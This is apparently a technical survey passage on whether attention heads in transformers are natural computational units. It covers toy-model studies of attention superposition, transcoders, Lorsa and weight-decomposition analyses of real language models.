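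Olsson and colleagues suggest two explanations. The head may follow one general rule, "find something similar and continue in the same way", which becomes literal copying when the text repeats exactly. Alternatively, it may copy literally when it reads a token's own embedding and more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have added. The difference would then come partly from the head's inputs, so its weights might still implement a single rule.

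It is also unclear whether the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 does one thing. Earlier work found that it attends to the correct option in a multiple-choice question and copies its label. Luger and colleagues found that on ordinary text it helps the model repeat something from earlier, for example when classifying the sentiment of a sentence or writing a dialogue between two speakers. The OV circuit always copies what it finds. The QK circuit seems to match "this content is relevant" with "about to produce the relevant content", but the features involved differ completely from case to case. PCA showed one continuous cloud with no clusters.

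We could try to settle this by using the QK circuit's weights to score pairs of query and key features that never occur together in text, such as a query feature for answering a multiple-choice question and a key feature for sentiment. These mismatched pairs should score about as high as matched ones if the head has one general rule, and close to zero if it has a separate rule for each case.

Luger and colleagues did a similar analysis of the key and query sides separately. They passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up pointing in a similar direction. The closest ones represented other types of relevant content, although they were nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. The query side showed the same pattern. In a similar analysis of the line-width head's behaviour on years, the closest features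 were all about years.

This favours a single general rule. However, similarity between keys can depend on the head's arbitrary internal coordinates, so the mismatched scores would be firmer evidence. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one job, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test against every case.

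Luger and colleagues had the opposite difficulty with another head in the same model. They found a precise rule, but it explains only part of the head's behaviour. This head attends mostly between names of places, people and teams. Given "Madrid", it attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. They suspected that the head avoids attending between things that belong together, and called this same-set suppression.

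To test it, they wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name most strongly to the foreign city. A head with no preference would do this about 20% of the time. The weights showed the same pattern. After subtracting the average query and key, a country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's query and key weights reverse the sign.

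The rule was much less clear in ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and in others all the places came from the same region. One example that looked like an exception did follow the rule. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", where an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts.

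The match was only partial. With other African countries in place of Ivory Coast, the median attention was 0.27, well above Zambia's but far below 0.87. The example also shows that a head's attention can look more haphazard than it is if we judge it by the words at the positions it attends to, because the relevant information at a position may have come from elsewhere. Luger and colleagues think that they have found part of what this head does with places, and that this part doesn't separate cleanly from the rest.

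### Testing whether a head has one job

These cases show why we need a criterion for "one thing". One option is to count the tasks that suffer when we remove a head. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) does this for image generators, classifying a head as polysemantic if removing it changes, by more than a set threshold, how the model distinguishes more than one visual property, such as colour and shape. This is easy to apply, but under a similar rule the answer-selection head would count as doing several things even if it always does the same thing, because many tasks depend on it.

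*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found a few heads that help with different grammatical problems in different languages. It suggests that these heads' outputs share a component that is useful for several tasks. The heads would then be general-purpose, rather than having several unrelated functions.

Counting descriptions instead of tasks has the opposite weakness, because a vague enough description fits any head. "Moves relevant information to where the model needs it" covers all three behaviours of the line-width head but doesn't help us predict any of them.

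Luger and colleagues propose splitting a head as a more direct test, but they haven't done it yet. For the line-width head, they would need to find weights for three new heads that each carry out one behaviour, then check that the three together reproduce the original head's output. *DUNE* (2026) does something comparable for neurons, replacing one polysemantic neuron with several whose incoming weights add up to the original's.

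Both parts of the test are necessary, because three copies of the original head, each with a third of its OV circuit, would reproduce its output exactly without separating anything.

The line-width head should be relatively easy to split. Its behaviour depends on whether the attending token is a line break, the end of a year or a later piece of a word. Each attending position has its own softmax weights, so the three behaviours don't compete for attention. But each new head would need somewhere harmless to attend when its behaviour doesn't apply. Otherwise it would add noise, like the redundant heads in Sagitova and colleagues' theory.

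A successful split would not prove that the original head had several jobs. For example, we could split an induction head into one head that copies the first half of the vocabulary and another that copies the second half. Together they might reproduce the original well, but "copy whatever came next" would still describe the original head better.

The rank of the pieces could help distinguish the two cases. If a head does three unrelated things using different directions, each new head needs only some of the original's dimensions. But half of a 50,000-token vocabulary can still fill all 64 dimensions of a head, so each half of the induction head would need about as many dimensions as the whole. The same would probably be true of splitting the answer-selection head by task, if its weights do map different types of relevant content to similar directions.

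Luger and colleagues expect a good decomposition to split the line-width head into three units and keep the answer-selection head as one large unit. They add that any of these units might extend into other heads. If so, we could split a head perfectly and still end up with fragments of larger computations.

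## Computations spread over heads in small controlled models

A head in a language model that looks like a fragment of something larger may be one that researchers haven't understood yet. In a small model trained on an artificial task, researchers know what the model has to compute, so they can check whether one head does it alone or several do it together. In some of these models, heads share a computation because there are too few of them, but in others they share it for other reasons.

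### Skip-trigrams

A skip-trigram is a pattern of three tokens, A … B → C, such as "keep … in → mind". If A appeared anywhere earlier and the current token is B, the next token is likely to be C. A head can implement a skip-trigram by attending from B back to A and raising the score of C.

A single head makes errors when several skip-trigrams share the same A but need different outputs, as in the earlier example of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", because the current token can change the strength of the head's output but not its content. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan call such skip-trigrams "OV-incoherent" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*.

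Two heads can handle more than two pairings of a current token with an answer. Suppose head 1 writes (1, 0) when it attends to A, and head 2 writes (0, 1). When the current token is B1, B2 or B3, the model should answer C1, C2 or C3, respectively. It scores these three answers by taking the dot product of the heads' total output with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), respectively. Any attention not on A goes to a resting token with a value of zero.

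| Current token | Attention to A (head 1, head 2) | Total output | Score of C1 | Score of C2 | Score of C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| B2 | 0, 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| B3 | 0.5, 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The right answer always ranks first, but the third output overlaps with the other two. After B3, the final softmax gives C3 a probability of 0.80 if the heads write vectors ten times as long, and 0.97 if they write vectors twenty times as long. The model can therefore suppress the interference by writing longer vectors, although each extra skip-trigram would crowd the directions further.

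Looking at one head alone in this example would be misleading. Head 1 attends to A from both B1 and B3 and promotes C1 each time, which is wrong for B3. If we delete head 2, the model predicts C1 after B3.

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain OV-incoherent skip-trigrams appeared more often than they would by chance. When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. They called this attention head superposition and warned against studying heads in isolation, but asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

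Mathwin and colleagues, in *Gated attention blocks*, repeated the experiment and found less spreading. They trained a four-head model on five skip-trigrams that all began with the same token. They counted a skip-trigram as belonging to one head if the model still ranked the right answer first no matter which combination of the other heads they deleted. Four of the five passed this test, and the fifth depended on all four heads.

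They then trained a layer of eight heads to reproduce the original layer's output. Each attention weight in the new layer passed through a learned gate between 0 and 1, and a penalty discouraged having several heads' gates open for the same pair of positions. The penalty was 1 for one fully open gate and about 1.59 for two half-open gates. In the new layer, every skip-trigram had its own head.

This shows that one head per skip-trigram is possible when there are enough heads. But the penalty favors that arrangement, so the result is weak evidence that skip-trigrams were the original model's real units. Mathwin and colleagues also didn't work out how the original heads produced their answers, and they noticed that the heads didn't always attend fully to the shared token.

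### A simpler solution to the same task

Conerly, Jermyn and Olah explained in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* that two heads can handle a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams without error. The first head always attends to the current token and promotes that token's answer, whether or not A appeared earlier. If A is present, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. If A is absent, the second head attends to the current token and writes the opposite of the first head's output.

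Suppose B1 should lead to C1 after A, and B2 to C2:

| Text | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A … B1 | +10 for C1 | 0 | +10 for C1 |
| A … B2 | +10 for C2 | 0 | +10 for C2 |
| B1 without A | +10 for C1 | −10 for C1 | 0 |
| B2 without A | +10 for C2 | −10 for C2 | 0 |

Neither head needs information about both the earlier token and the current one. Adding another skip-trigram requires only a new entry in each head's OV circuit, and the number of heads stays at two. In an ordinary language model, even one head might be enough, because the direct path from a token's embedding to the output could do what the first head does. The toy models' embeddings were too simple for that.

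So the number of skip-trigrams was a bad estimate of how many things the layer had to do. Two rules cover all the skip-trigrams: "promote the current token's answer" and "cancel that unless A is present". The second is a priority rule, which a list of skip-trigrams can't express. Skip-trigrams also can't express Hsu and Xu's XOR task, because knowing only one of the two random bits leaves both answers equally likely.

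Conerly and colleagues were no longer certain that their example was attention head superposition. A critic later argued that the task had never required superposition, because a copying head and a negative copying head solve it perfectly. On this view, the researchers had mistaken an algorithm they didn't recognise for a compressed version of the one they expected.

The criticism seems right about superposition, but it doesn't show that the heads in trained models were good units. A solution with one rule per head existed, but Conerly and colleagues report that trained models don't separate cleanly into the two roles. Instead, their heads divide the skip-trigrams between them.

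### Opposite preference orders

A follow-up toy task from later in 2023 favors spreading the computation over several heads for a different reason. The current token is always the same, and the answer depends on which two of four signal tokens appeared earlier. The same signal token can appear twice, so there are ten possible answers. What a head should copy from one signal token therefore depends on the other one.

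In models with two heads, the heads usually learned to prioritize signal tokens in opposite orders. In one model, the first head attended to the first token present in the order 1, 4, 3, 2, and the second head did the same with the order 2, 3, 4, 1.

Suppose the text contains 3 and 4. The first head attends to 4. It would have attended to 1 if 1 had been there, so its OV circuit can leave out (4, 1) and promote only (4, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 2). The second head attends to 3. It would have attended to 2 if 2 had been there, so its OV circuit can leave out (3, 2) and promote only (3, 3), (3, 4) and (3, 1). Ignoring order, the only pair both heads promote is 3 and 4. This works for every pair because the two heads prioritize the numbers in exactly opposite orders.

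Each head's output thus carries information about tokens it isn't attending to. A researcher who looked only at the first head would see it attend to 4 and promote three answers, two of them wrong. The head's rule makes sense only when combined with the other head's rule.

Here too, critics found a simpler solution. A single head of dimension four or more can attend equally to both signal tokens. Each token can then add 3 points to the pair of itself with itself and 2 points to every other pair that contains it. If the text contains 3 and 4, the correct pair (3, 4) gets 4 points and any other pair gets at most 3. If it contains two 3s, (3, 3) gets 6 points and the next best pairs get 4.

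The designers of the task accepted this and agreed that they had used "superposition" too loosely. They replied that two heads of dimension one still solve the task perfectly, and that models with two larger heads still tended to learn opposite orders rather than the simpler method. So the heads shared the computation even when one of them could have done it alone.

### Compressing five heads into two

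One way to answer such objections is to build a model that certainly has more attentional features than heads, as Jermyn, Olah and Conerly did in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They started with five "true" features, each consisting of a random sparse attention pattern and a fixed sparse OV circuit. The target was the sum of the five features' outputs, passed through a ReLU.

The model had to imitate this sum with two heads. It received the five attention patterns and learned a matrix that mixed them into two, and it used the same matrix to mix the five OV circuits into two. Let m_f be the pair of numbers that gives feature f's share in each head. Multiplying everything out, the model's output before the ReLU is

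Σ_f Σ_g (m_f · m_g) A^f X W_OV^g

The terms with f = g are the five features. The other terms are mistakes, in which the layer attends where feature f should but writes what feature g should. The size of each mistake depends on the angle between m_f and m_g, as with ordinary features in superposition.

The trained model arranged the features in a geometry that closely resembled the geometry in *Toy Models of Superposition*. This geometry mostly disappeared when the OV circuits were dense, probably because a sparse OV circuit affects only a few output coordinates, so a mistaken term rarely does much damage, whereas a dense circuit would spread every mistake over the whole output.

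This model is a much clearer case of superposition than the skip-trigram models, but it isn't clearly a model of attention heads. It mixes attention patterns after the softmax instead of learning the queries and keys that produce them, so the mixed weights can be negative and need not sum to one. The model therefore shows that superposition would work if heads could combine attention patterns freely, but it doesn't show how far they can.

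### Predicting a hidden process

A newer set of experiments uses real softmax heads and tasks with a known best solution. The tasks come from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. To predict the next token as well as possible, an observer who sees only the tokens has to track how likely each hidden state is.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained one-layer transformers on a process with three hidden states. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays put. If a given state has probability p now, its probability one step later is

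x + (1 − 3x)p

In the long run every state has probability 1/3, and each step multiplies a state's distance from that probability by λ = 1 − 3x, an eigenvalue of the process. Evidence from a token n positions back should therefore count λ^n times as much as evidence from the current token. When x is 0.15, λ is 0.55, and the weight of the evidence falls to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17 over three steps.

One head can do this. In the trained models, attention fell with distance almost exactly as λ^n and hardly depended on which tokens were present. For each of the three possible tokens, the OV circuit wrote a vector pointing to a different corner of a triangle. Adding up evidence this way is slightly suboptimal because it treats each token separately, but the MLP layer then moved the result close to the optimal one.

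If x is above 1/3, λ is negative. For example, when x is 0.5, the process never stays in the same state, and λ is −0.5. A token's evidence should then be multiplied by −0.5 after one step, 0.25 after two and −0.125 after three. A single head can't alternate the sign this way, because its attention weights are never negative and its OV circuit always writes the same vector for the same token at the same position.

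Two heads can solve the problem if one attends at even distances and writes the evidence, while the other attends at odd distances and writes its opposite. Piotrowski and colleagues found that models with two heads learned this solution, while models with one head predicted worse and represented the hidden states incompletely. The rule "multiply by λ at each step" needs two heads in this case because softmax attention weights cannot be negative, so a researcher who studied either head alone would find only half of the rule.

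### Separate factors, shared heads

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five such processes running in parallel. Each process, or factor, emits a hidden symbol at each step, and every combination of five symbols has its own token. The model receives one of 432 tokens, and nothing in the data marks it as a combination.

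The five factors have three-dimensional hidden states. A model that tracked every joint combination would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each factor separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained models, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream. Models of width 480, which had room for all 242 dimensions, were just as strongly biased toward the smaller representation.

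Shai and colleagues found each factor's subspace by varying that factor's symbols while holding the others fixed. The five factors needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together. The two counts would have matched if the subspaces had been exactly perpendicular, so the subspaces were close to perpendicular. They were already separated in the token embeddings, before any attention layer.

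Models tended to represent factors separately even when this hurt their predictions. Replacing some tokens with random ones entangled the factors, so a separate representation lost useful information. The models still learned the separate representation first, and expanded it later if the loss was large enough.

The layer reads and writes the factors in separate subspaces. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) tests whether it also uses separate heads for them, in transformers trained on factored processes. It finds that the layer need not, because the task fixes only what the heads write in total.

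To see why, take the simplest case, in which attention depends only on distance. Let A^h(n) be head h's attention to the token n positions back, and let c_f^h be how strongly, and with what sign, the head writes that token's evidence into factor f's subspace. Factor f is correct if

Σ_h A^h(n) c_f^h = λ_f^n for every distance n

This equation doesn't determine which head does what. Given one solution, we can get another by mixing the attention patterns with any invertible matrix that keeps the attention weights positive and their total at most one, then adjusting the writing strengths to compensate. A softmax can produce these new patterns, so the new parts are real heads. The parts we got earlier by mixing patterns after the softmax weren't heads, because some of their weights were negative.

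For example, suppose one factor has λ = 0.6 and another has λ = −0.3. Two heads can handle both. Each head writes the first factor's evidence with strength 1. The first head also writes the second factor's evidence with strength 1, while the second head writes it with strength −1. The first factor then receives the sum of the two attention weights, and the second factor receives their difference.

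| Distance | First head's attention | Second head's attention | Sum, for λ = 0.6 | Difference, for λ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.135 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.0945 | 0.1215 | 0.216 | −0.027 |

The sums are exactly 0.6, 0.6² and 0.6³, and the differences are the powers of −0.3. The remaining attention can go to a resting token. But the patterns themselves look arbitrary. The first head attends more to the token two positions back than to the one just before. This gives no indication that the layer is tracking two independent processes almost as simply as possible.

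This is compatible with the theorems that heads are structurally privileged, because two layers with different heads can produce the same outputs on every text the process generates and still differ on other inputs.

### What decides how heads divide the work

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes three regimes: a head may specialise in one factor, several heads may jointly implement one factor, or a head may contribute to several factors. The regime that emerges depends on the processes' eigenvalues, the number of heads and how training unfolds, as the two-factor example illustrates.

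If two independent factors both have eigenvalue λ = 0.6, they need the same attention pattern, so one head can handle both by writing into both subspaces. If their eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.3, they need different patterns, and two heads can each handle one factor.

When the factors are 0.6 and −0.3, three heads can split the work cleanly, with one head for the first factor and an even-odd pair for the second. Two heads can't, because the second factor would have only one head, which couldn't alternate in sign, so at least one head must work on both factors.

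Often several arrangements achieve the same loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one the model learns. With eigenvalues of 0.6 and 0.3, for instance, two heads could handle one factor each, or one could attend in proportion to the sum of the two required patterns and the other in proportion to their difference. Which arrangement emerges must then depend on the starting weights and the order in which the model learns things. Sagitova and colleagues' theory, in which heads first learn a shared signal and only later diverge, offers one explanation of how this could happen.

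The two-head example has as many heads as factors, and the heads' contributions add up exactly, leaving no interference for a later layer to filter out. The sharing is therefore not superposition in the strict sense. Apparent noise in one head's pattern cancels in the sum. So a polysemantic head, or a computation spread over several heads, doesn't by itself show that the model has too few heads to give each factor its own.

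### Measuring the combined contribution

If the individual patterns can be arbitrary, it makes sense to measure something that the task fixes. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* proposes effective subspace attention, a single number that combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write into a given subspace. In the simplified example, this number corresponds to the left-hand side of the equation, which is 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216 for the first factor, and −0.3, 0.09 and −0.027 for the second.

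Unlike an ordinary attention weight, this number can be negative. It also stays the same if we redistribute the computation among the heads without changing their total output. In the study, it recovered the predicted computation when the individual attention patterns were unreadable. This supports treating the layer's combined contribution to a subspace as the unit of computation, at least for these tasks.

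The sum doesn't show what each head contributes, though. One head could contribute 5 and another −4.4, giving the required 0.6, but removing either would badly damage the prediction. We still need to know what a head writes to predict the effect of deleting or editing it. The measure also requires a subspace to start from. In a factored process, researchers can find one by varying a single factor, but they don't have a list of the factors behind ordinary text.

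There are other reasons to expect language models to behave differently. In the simplest processes, useful attention depends mostly on distance, so many combinations of heads can produce the right total. Heads that attend to particular content may be more constrained, because their patterns have to add up correctly on a far wider range of texts. Piotrowski and colleagues also warn that their single-layer analysis may miss how heads interact in deeper models.

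Researchers can use small models to show that heads sometimes share a computation and to identify conditions that make them do it, but not to measure how common this is in language models. A researcher who builds a factored process chooses both the number of factors and the number of heads. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, but nobody knows how many separate attention rules would help to predict its text, or how many of those rules could share a pattern.

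## Computations spread over heads in trained language models

Nobody has a list of the computations inside a trained language model, so researchers can't directly check how many heads each one uses. Instead, they rebuild an attention layer out of many simple parts and compare those parts with the original heads. Several groups have found parts that draw on more than one head, but a method that allows parts to spread over heads may also cause some of the spreading.

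### Features that can use several heads

*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, April 2025) describes multi-token transcoders trained on single layers of an 18-layer language model at Anthropic. A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce what a layer does with only a few features active at a time. The multi-token version also moves features between positions, as attention does.

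Each feature has an encoder, which measures how strongly the feature is present at each position, and a decoder, which is the vector it adds wherever it arrives. In between, the feature moves along its own attention pattern, a mixture of the original heads' patterns:

P_f = m_f^0 I + m_f^1 A^1 + m_f^2 A^2 + … + m_f^H A^H

The learned numbers m_f are the feature's head loadings, and the identity matrix I lets a feature remain at its current position. Suppose a feature has loadings of 0.6 and 0.4 on two heads, and the attention weights from the current position to a source token are 0.9 and 0.5 in those heads. The combined weight is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, so a feature with strength 10 at the source arrives with strength 7.4.

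Many of the 100,000 features were easy to interpret. One attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. The features for continuing repeated text rely mainly on known induction heads. Other features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single softmax can do.

Jermyn and colleagues measured spreading by training a second version in which each feature could use only one head. At equal error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse and more often attended between tokens with no apparent connection. The researchers took this as moderate support for attention superposition.

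### Spreading or flexibility

The unrestricted transcoder can reproduce the one-head version by setting all but one of each feature's loadings to zero, so with good training it should never do worse, and some gap is unsurprising. The extra numbers are too few to explain the gap. In a layer with 12 heads and a 768-dimensional residual stream, the loadings would add 12 numbers to the 1,536 in a feature's encoder and decoder. The gap arises because the feature can use patterns that no single head has.

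That would help if heads do share computations. Suppose two heads both write "plural" when they attend to a certain noun. Their attention weights on the noun are 0.6 and 0.3 in one text, and 0.2 and 0.7 in another. The total is 0.9 in both texts, so a single feature with a loading of 1 on each head reproduces it exactly. A feature tied to the first head would need a loading of 1.5 in the first text and 4.5 in the second. The one-head transcoder therefore needs two features to do what the unrestricted transcoder does with a single feature.

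But the same saving can appear when each head performs a separate computation. Suppose one head always moves "plural" from the previous word, and another always moves it from the subject of the sentence. After "the keys to the cabinets", the first head moves "plural" from "cabinets" and the second moves it from "keys". Training penalises active features, so it favours an unrestricted transcoder that uses one "plural" feature with loadings on both heads. That feature would count as spread, although each head carries out a complete rule by itself.

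The features in the one-head version could also be less interpretable because one head does several jobs, rather than because several heads share one job. A feature tied to such a head uses the head's whole attention pattern, including the parts that serve its other jobs. Mixing in other heads' patterns can dilute or cancel this unwanted attention.

Choosing a single head for each feature may also make training harder, which would widen the gap. A useful control would be to train both versions on a layer where each head is known to do a separate job. Any gap there would come from flexibility or training, so a much larger gap in the language model would be better evidence that its computations are spread over heads. The factor of two to four is consistent with widespread sharing but doesn't measure how much sharing there is.

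### The size of the shared units

Jermyn and colleagues also grouped features with similar loadings, and the groups made sense. One contained features for repeated text in computer code, and another seemed to help predict delimiters such as brackets. Features with the same loadings have the same attention pattern, so they differ only in what they move. A whole group could therefore be one unit, an attentional feature with a high-rank OV circuit. The transcoder would have to split such a unit because each transcoder feature writes a single direction.

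The group sizes followed a smooth power law across a wide range of choices for the number of groups. If attentional features came in two distinct types, such as narrow skip-trigrams and broad copying rules, there should have been many small groups and a few large ones. The groups seem to have no preferred size between a single direction and a broad copying rule.

Jermyn and colleagues also asked whether the rule for where to attend and the rule for what to move belong together. They trained a sparse autoencoder to find features without regard to movement, then moved those features through single heads. They compared this method with transcoders that learned features and movement together, also with one head per feature. The autoencoder method did slightly better when very few features were active but the same or substantially worse otherwise, and its features were harder to interpret. This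 favours treating the two rules as one unit, but it doesn't show that the unit spans several heads.

### Computations in more than one layer

A computation could also be spread across layers. Jermyn and colleagues tested this by training sparse autoencoders on value vectors from layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads in the 18-layer model. They trained one autoencoder on both layers together and one on each layer separately. At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features as the two single-layer ones combined. They considered this significant evidence that representations in attention extend across layers.

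The shared residual stream offers a simpler explanation. A head computes its values from the residual stream before it moves information between tokens. If layer 3 adds the information that a word is a surname, and nothing removes it, the values in layers 4 and 10 can both contain it. If both layers' values contained 40 such properties of a token, separate autoencoders would need 40 active features each, or 80 in total, while a joint autoencoder would need 40.

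We would therefore expect half as many active features if the two layers read mostly the same information, even if their heads attend to different places for unrelated reasons. The result is good evidence that the layers share inputs, but a shared computation would also require their attention patterns and outputs to fit together. Both layers contain strong induction heads, so their inputs may be more alike than those of most pairs of layers.

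### Rebuilding a layer with more heads

Transcoders can't explain why a head attends where it does, because they take its attention pattern as given. Before turning to them, Jermyn and colleagues tried a more ambitious approach, an attention replacement layer, which has many more heads than the original layer and is trained to give the same outputs. Each new head has its own softmax, and they hoped each would implement one attentional feature.

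They needed a penalty that would separate unrelated rules without cutting a single broad rule into pieces. They settled on

(‖W_QK‖_* × ‖W_OV‖_*)^β, with β between ½ and 1

for each head, where ‖W‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Take β = 0.75 and suppose every singular value is 1. A head that holds two unrelated skip-trigrams needs two terms in each circuit, so it costs (2 × 2)^0.75 = 2.83. Two heads with one skip-trigram each cost 1 + 1 = 2, and the penalty favours the split.

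A copying head with four terms in each circuit has a penalty of (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8. Dividing its OV circuit among four heads raises the total penalty to 4 × (4 × 1)^0.75 ≈ 11.3, because each head still needs the whole QK circuit to find the right place. The penalty therefore keeps the copying head whole.

The trained layers contained heads for particular skip-trigrams and heads that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy. Jermyn and colleagues suspected they had not found a good way to train the layer. Scaling it to many heads was difficult, and they had no clear measure for comparing designs. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether real heads share computations.

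He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got a related design to work by giving up some of its independence. Their Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) replaces each attention layer with thousands of heads, each of which reads one direction from the source token and writes one direction at the destination. Only the most strongly activated heads contribute at each position.

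Each group of 64 or 128 new heads shares one QK circuit, which keeps the original head dimension. A group is therefore almost an ordinary head, but with output directions that can switch on and off separately.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

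Lorsa computes its own queries and keys and produces each attention pattern with a softmax. It therefore avoids an objection to both the multi-token transcoders and the toy model with five features and two heads, which is that they mix patterns after the softmax. If one Lorsa head reproduces something that two original heads do together, a single softmax can at least approximate their joint rule for where to attend.

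### How many original heads each Lorsa unit uses

He et al. traced each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M back to the original heads. At each token, they wrote the Lorsa head's output as a combination of the original heads' outputs and treated the coefficients as shares. They averaged these shares over more than a million tokens and counted how many original heads it took to reach 90%. About half of the Lorsa heads needed one original head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and an eighth needed more. The paper's main text gives the proportion of spread Lorsa heads as about 25%, which matches the proportion that needed three or more original heads.

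One unit predicts "you" in repeated text when the current word, such as "thank" or "with", was followed by "you" earlier. Two heads in the same layer contribute almost equally to it. Both are induction heads, so each can copy repeated text by itself. Although the unit spans two heads, looking at either one alone would still give the right idea of what it does.

The 90% threshold makes the count sensitive to small errors. Suppose two original heads write (1, 0) and (0.90, 0.44), which are 26 degrees apart, and a Lorsa head writes (1, 0.1). The Lorsa head's output is less than 6 degrees from the first head's, but it equals 0.79 times the first output plus 0.23 times the second. The Lorsa head would therefore count as spread over two heads, even though it might be a slightly inaccurate copy of what the first head does alone. Errors of this size are plausible, because Lorsa left about 11% of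 the variance in the original layer's output unexplained in one set of tests.

On the other hand, Lorsa is trained only to match the total output of the original heads, without reference to which head produced what. If head boundaries had no functional meaning, it would be surprising for half of Lorsa's units to come almost entirely from single heads. He et al. present their results as evidence of attention superposition, but the results are also some of the better evidence that the head is often a natural unit.

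In tests of its design, Lorsa performed much worse when it had fewer separate QK circuits than the original layer had heads, or when those circuits had fewer dimensions than the original heads. When the researchers fixed the QK circuits to those of the original heads, the unexplained variance rose only from 11.3% to 12.4%. They concluded that Lorsa learns something not in the original circuits, but the small increase suggests that those circuits already provide most of what Lorsa uses.

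Even with smaller units, researchers sometimes have to study several together. When Llama 3.1 8B completes "36+62=", three Lorsa heads identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Each head has a clear meaning on its own, but it takes all three to single out 36. Three more heads identify 62 in the same way.

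### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Transcoders and Lorsa both build a substitute for the attention layer. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the research company Goodfire, instead divided up the model's own weights, in the four-layer, 67-million-parameter model described at the start. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

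W = v_1 u_1^T + v_2 u_2^T + … + remainder

Subcomponent c measures how much of the direction v_c is present in its input and adds that much of u_c to the output. This resembles the singular value decomposition, except that the directions don't have to be perpendicular and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions.

The method also trains a network to estimate each subcomponent's causal importance, a number between 0 and 1, at every position in a text. Where the importance is 0, we should be able to remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output, whereas an importance of 1 means it has to stay.

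This must hold when any combination of unimportant subcomponents is removed, not only when all of them are. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 5. Removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the score a lot, so both count as important. Training checks this by removing random combinations and by searching for those whose removal does the most damage. It also penalises the number of important subcomponents and how often each one is important.

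The decomposition produced about 10,000 subcomponents that the model used, of which about 205 mattered at a typical position. The number in use stayed nearly the same when the method was run with half, double or four times as many subcomponents available. Transcoder features, by contrast, kept splitting into narrower ones as the dictionary grew. The stable count makes it somewhat more likely that the subcomponents reflect divisions in the model and not just the size of the dictionary.

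### Looking back at recent tokens

Bushnaq and colleagues focused on the second of the model's four attention layers. It has six heads, and its joined query matrix contained 15 subcomponents in use. Each writes a vector of 768 numbers, with a slice of 128 for each head. No query or key subcomponent had all its weight in one head, and most had some in every head.

The largest query subcomponent, number 316, was important on 96.7% of tokens. Its usual partner, key subcomponent 329, was important on 99.8%. In several heads, the two together raise the attention scores of nearby tokens and lower or barely affect those of distant ones. Removing subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

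The heads might still have been copies of each other, all fetching the same information from the same place. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads' OV circuits read from and write to, giving more weight to directions along which the data vary and using random matrices as a baseline. Similarity was about what chance predicts or slightly lower for the subspaces the heads read from, and about what chance predicts or slightly higher for those they write to.

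The heads seem to attend by a shared rule but move mostly different information. The researchers suggest that this lets the layer move more information from recent tokens than one head could. A head in this model can move at most 128 dimensions from each token, while five heads with separate subspaces could move up to 640. The researchers describe these differences from chance as weak, and the comparison can't show what later layers do with the information.

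Subcomponent 316 also interacts with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair makes most heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text, but at different distances. Two heads attend a few tokens back, and another attends much further back. We could call this one computation with several ranges or several computations with a common part, and the decomposition alone doesn't show which description is better.

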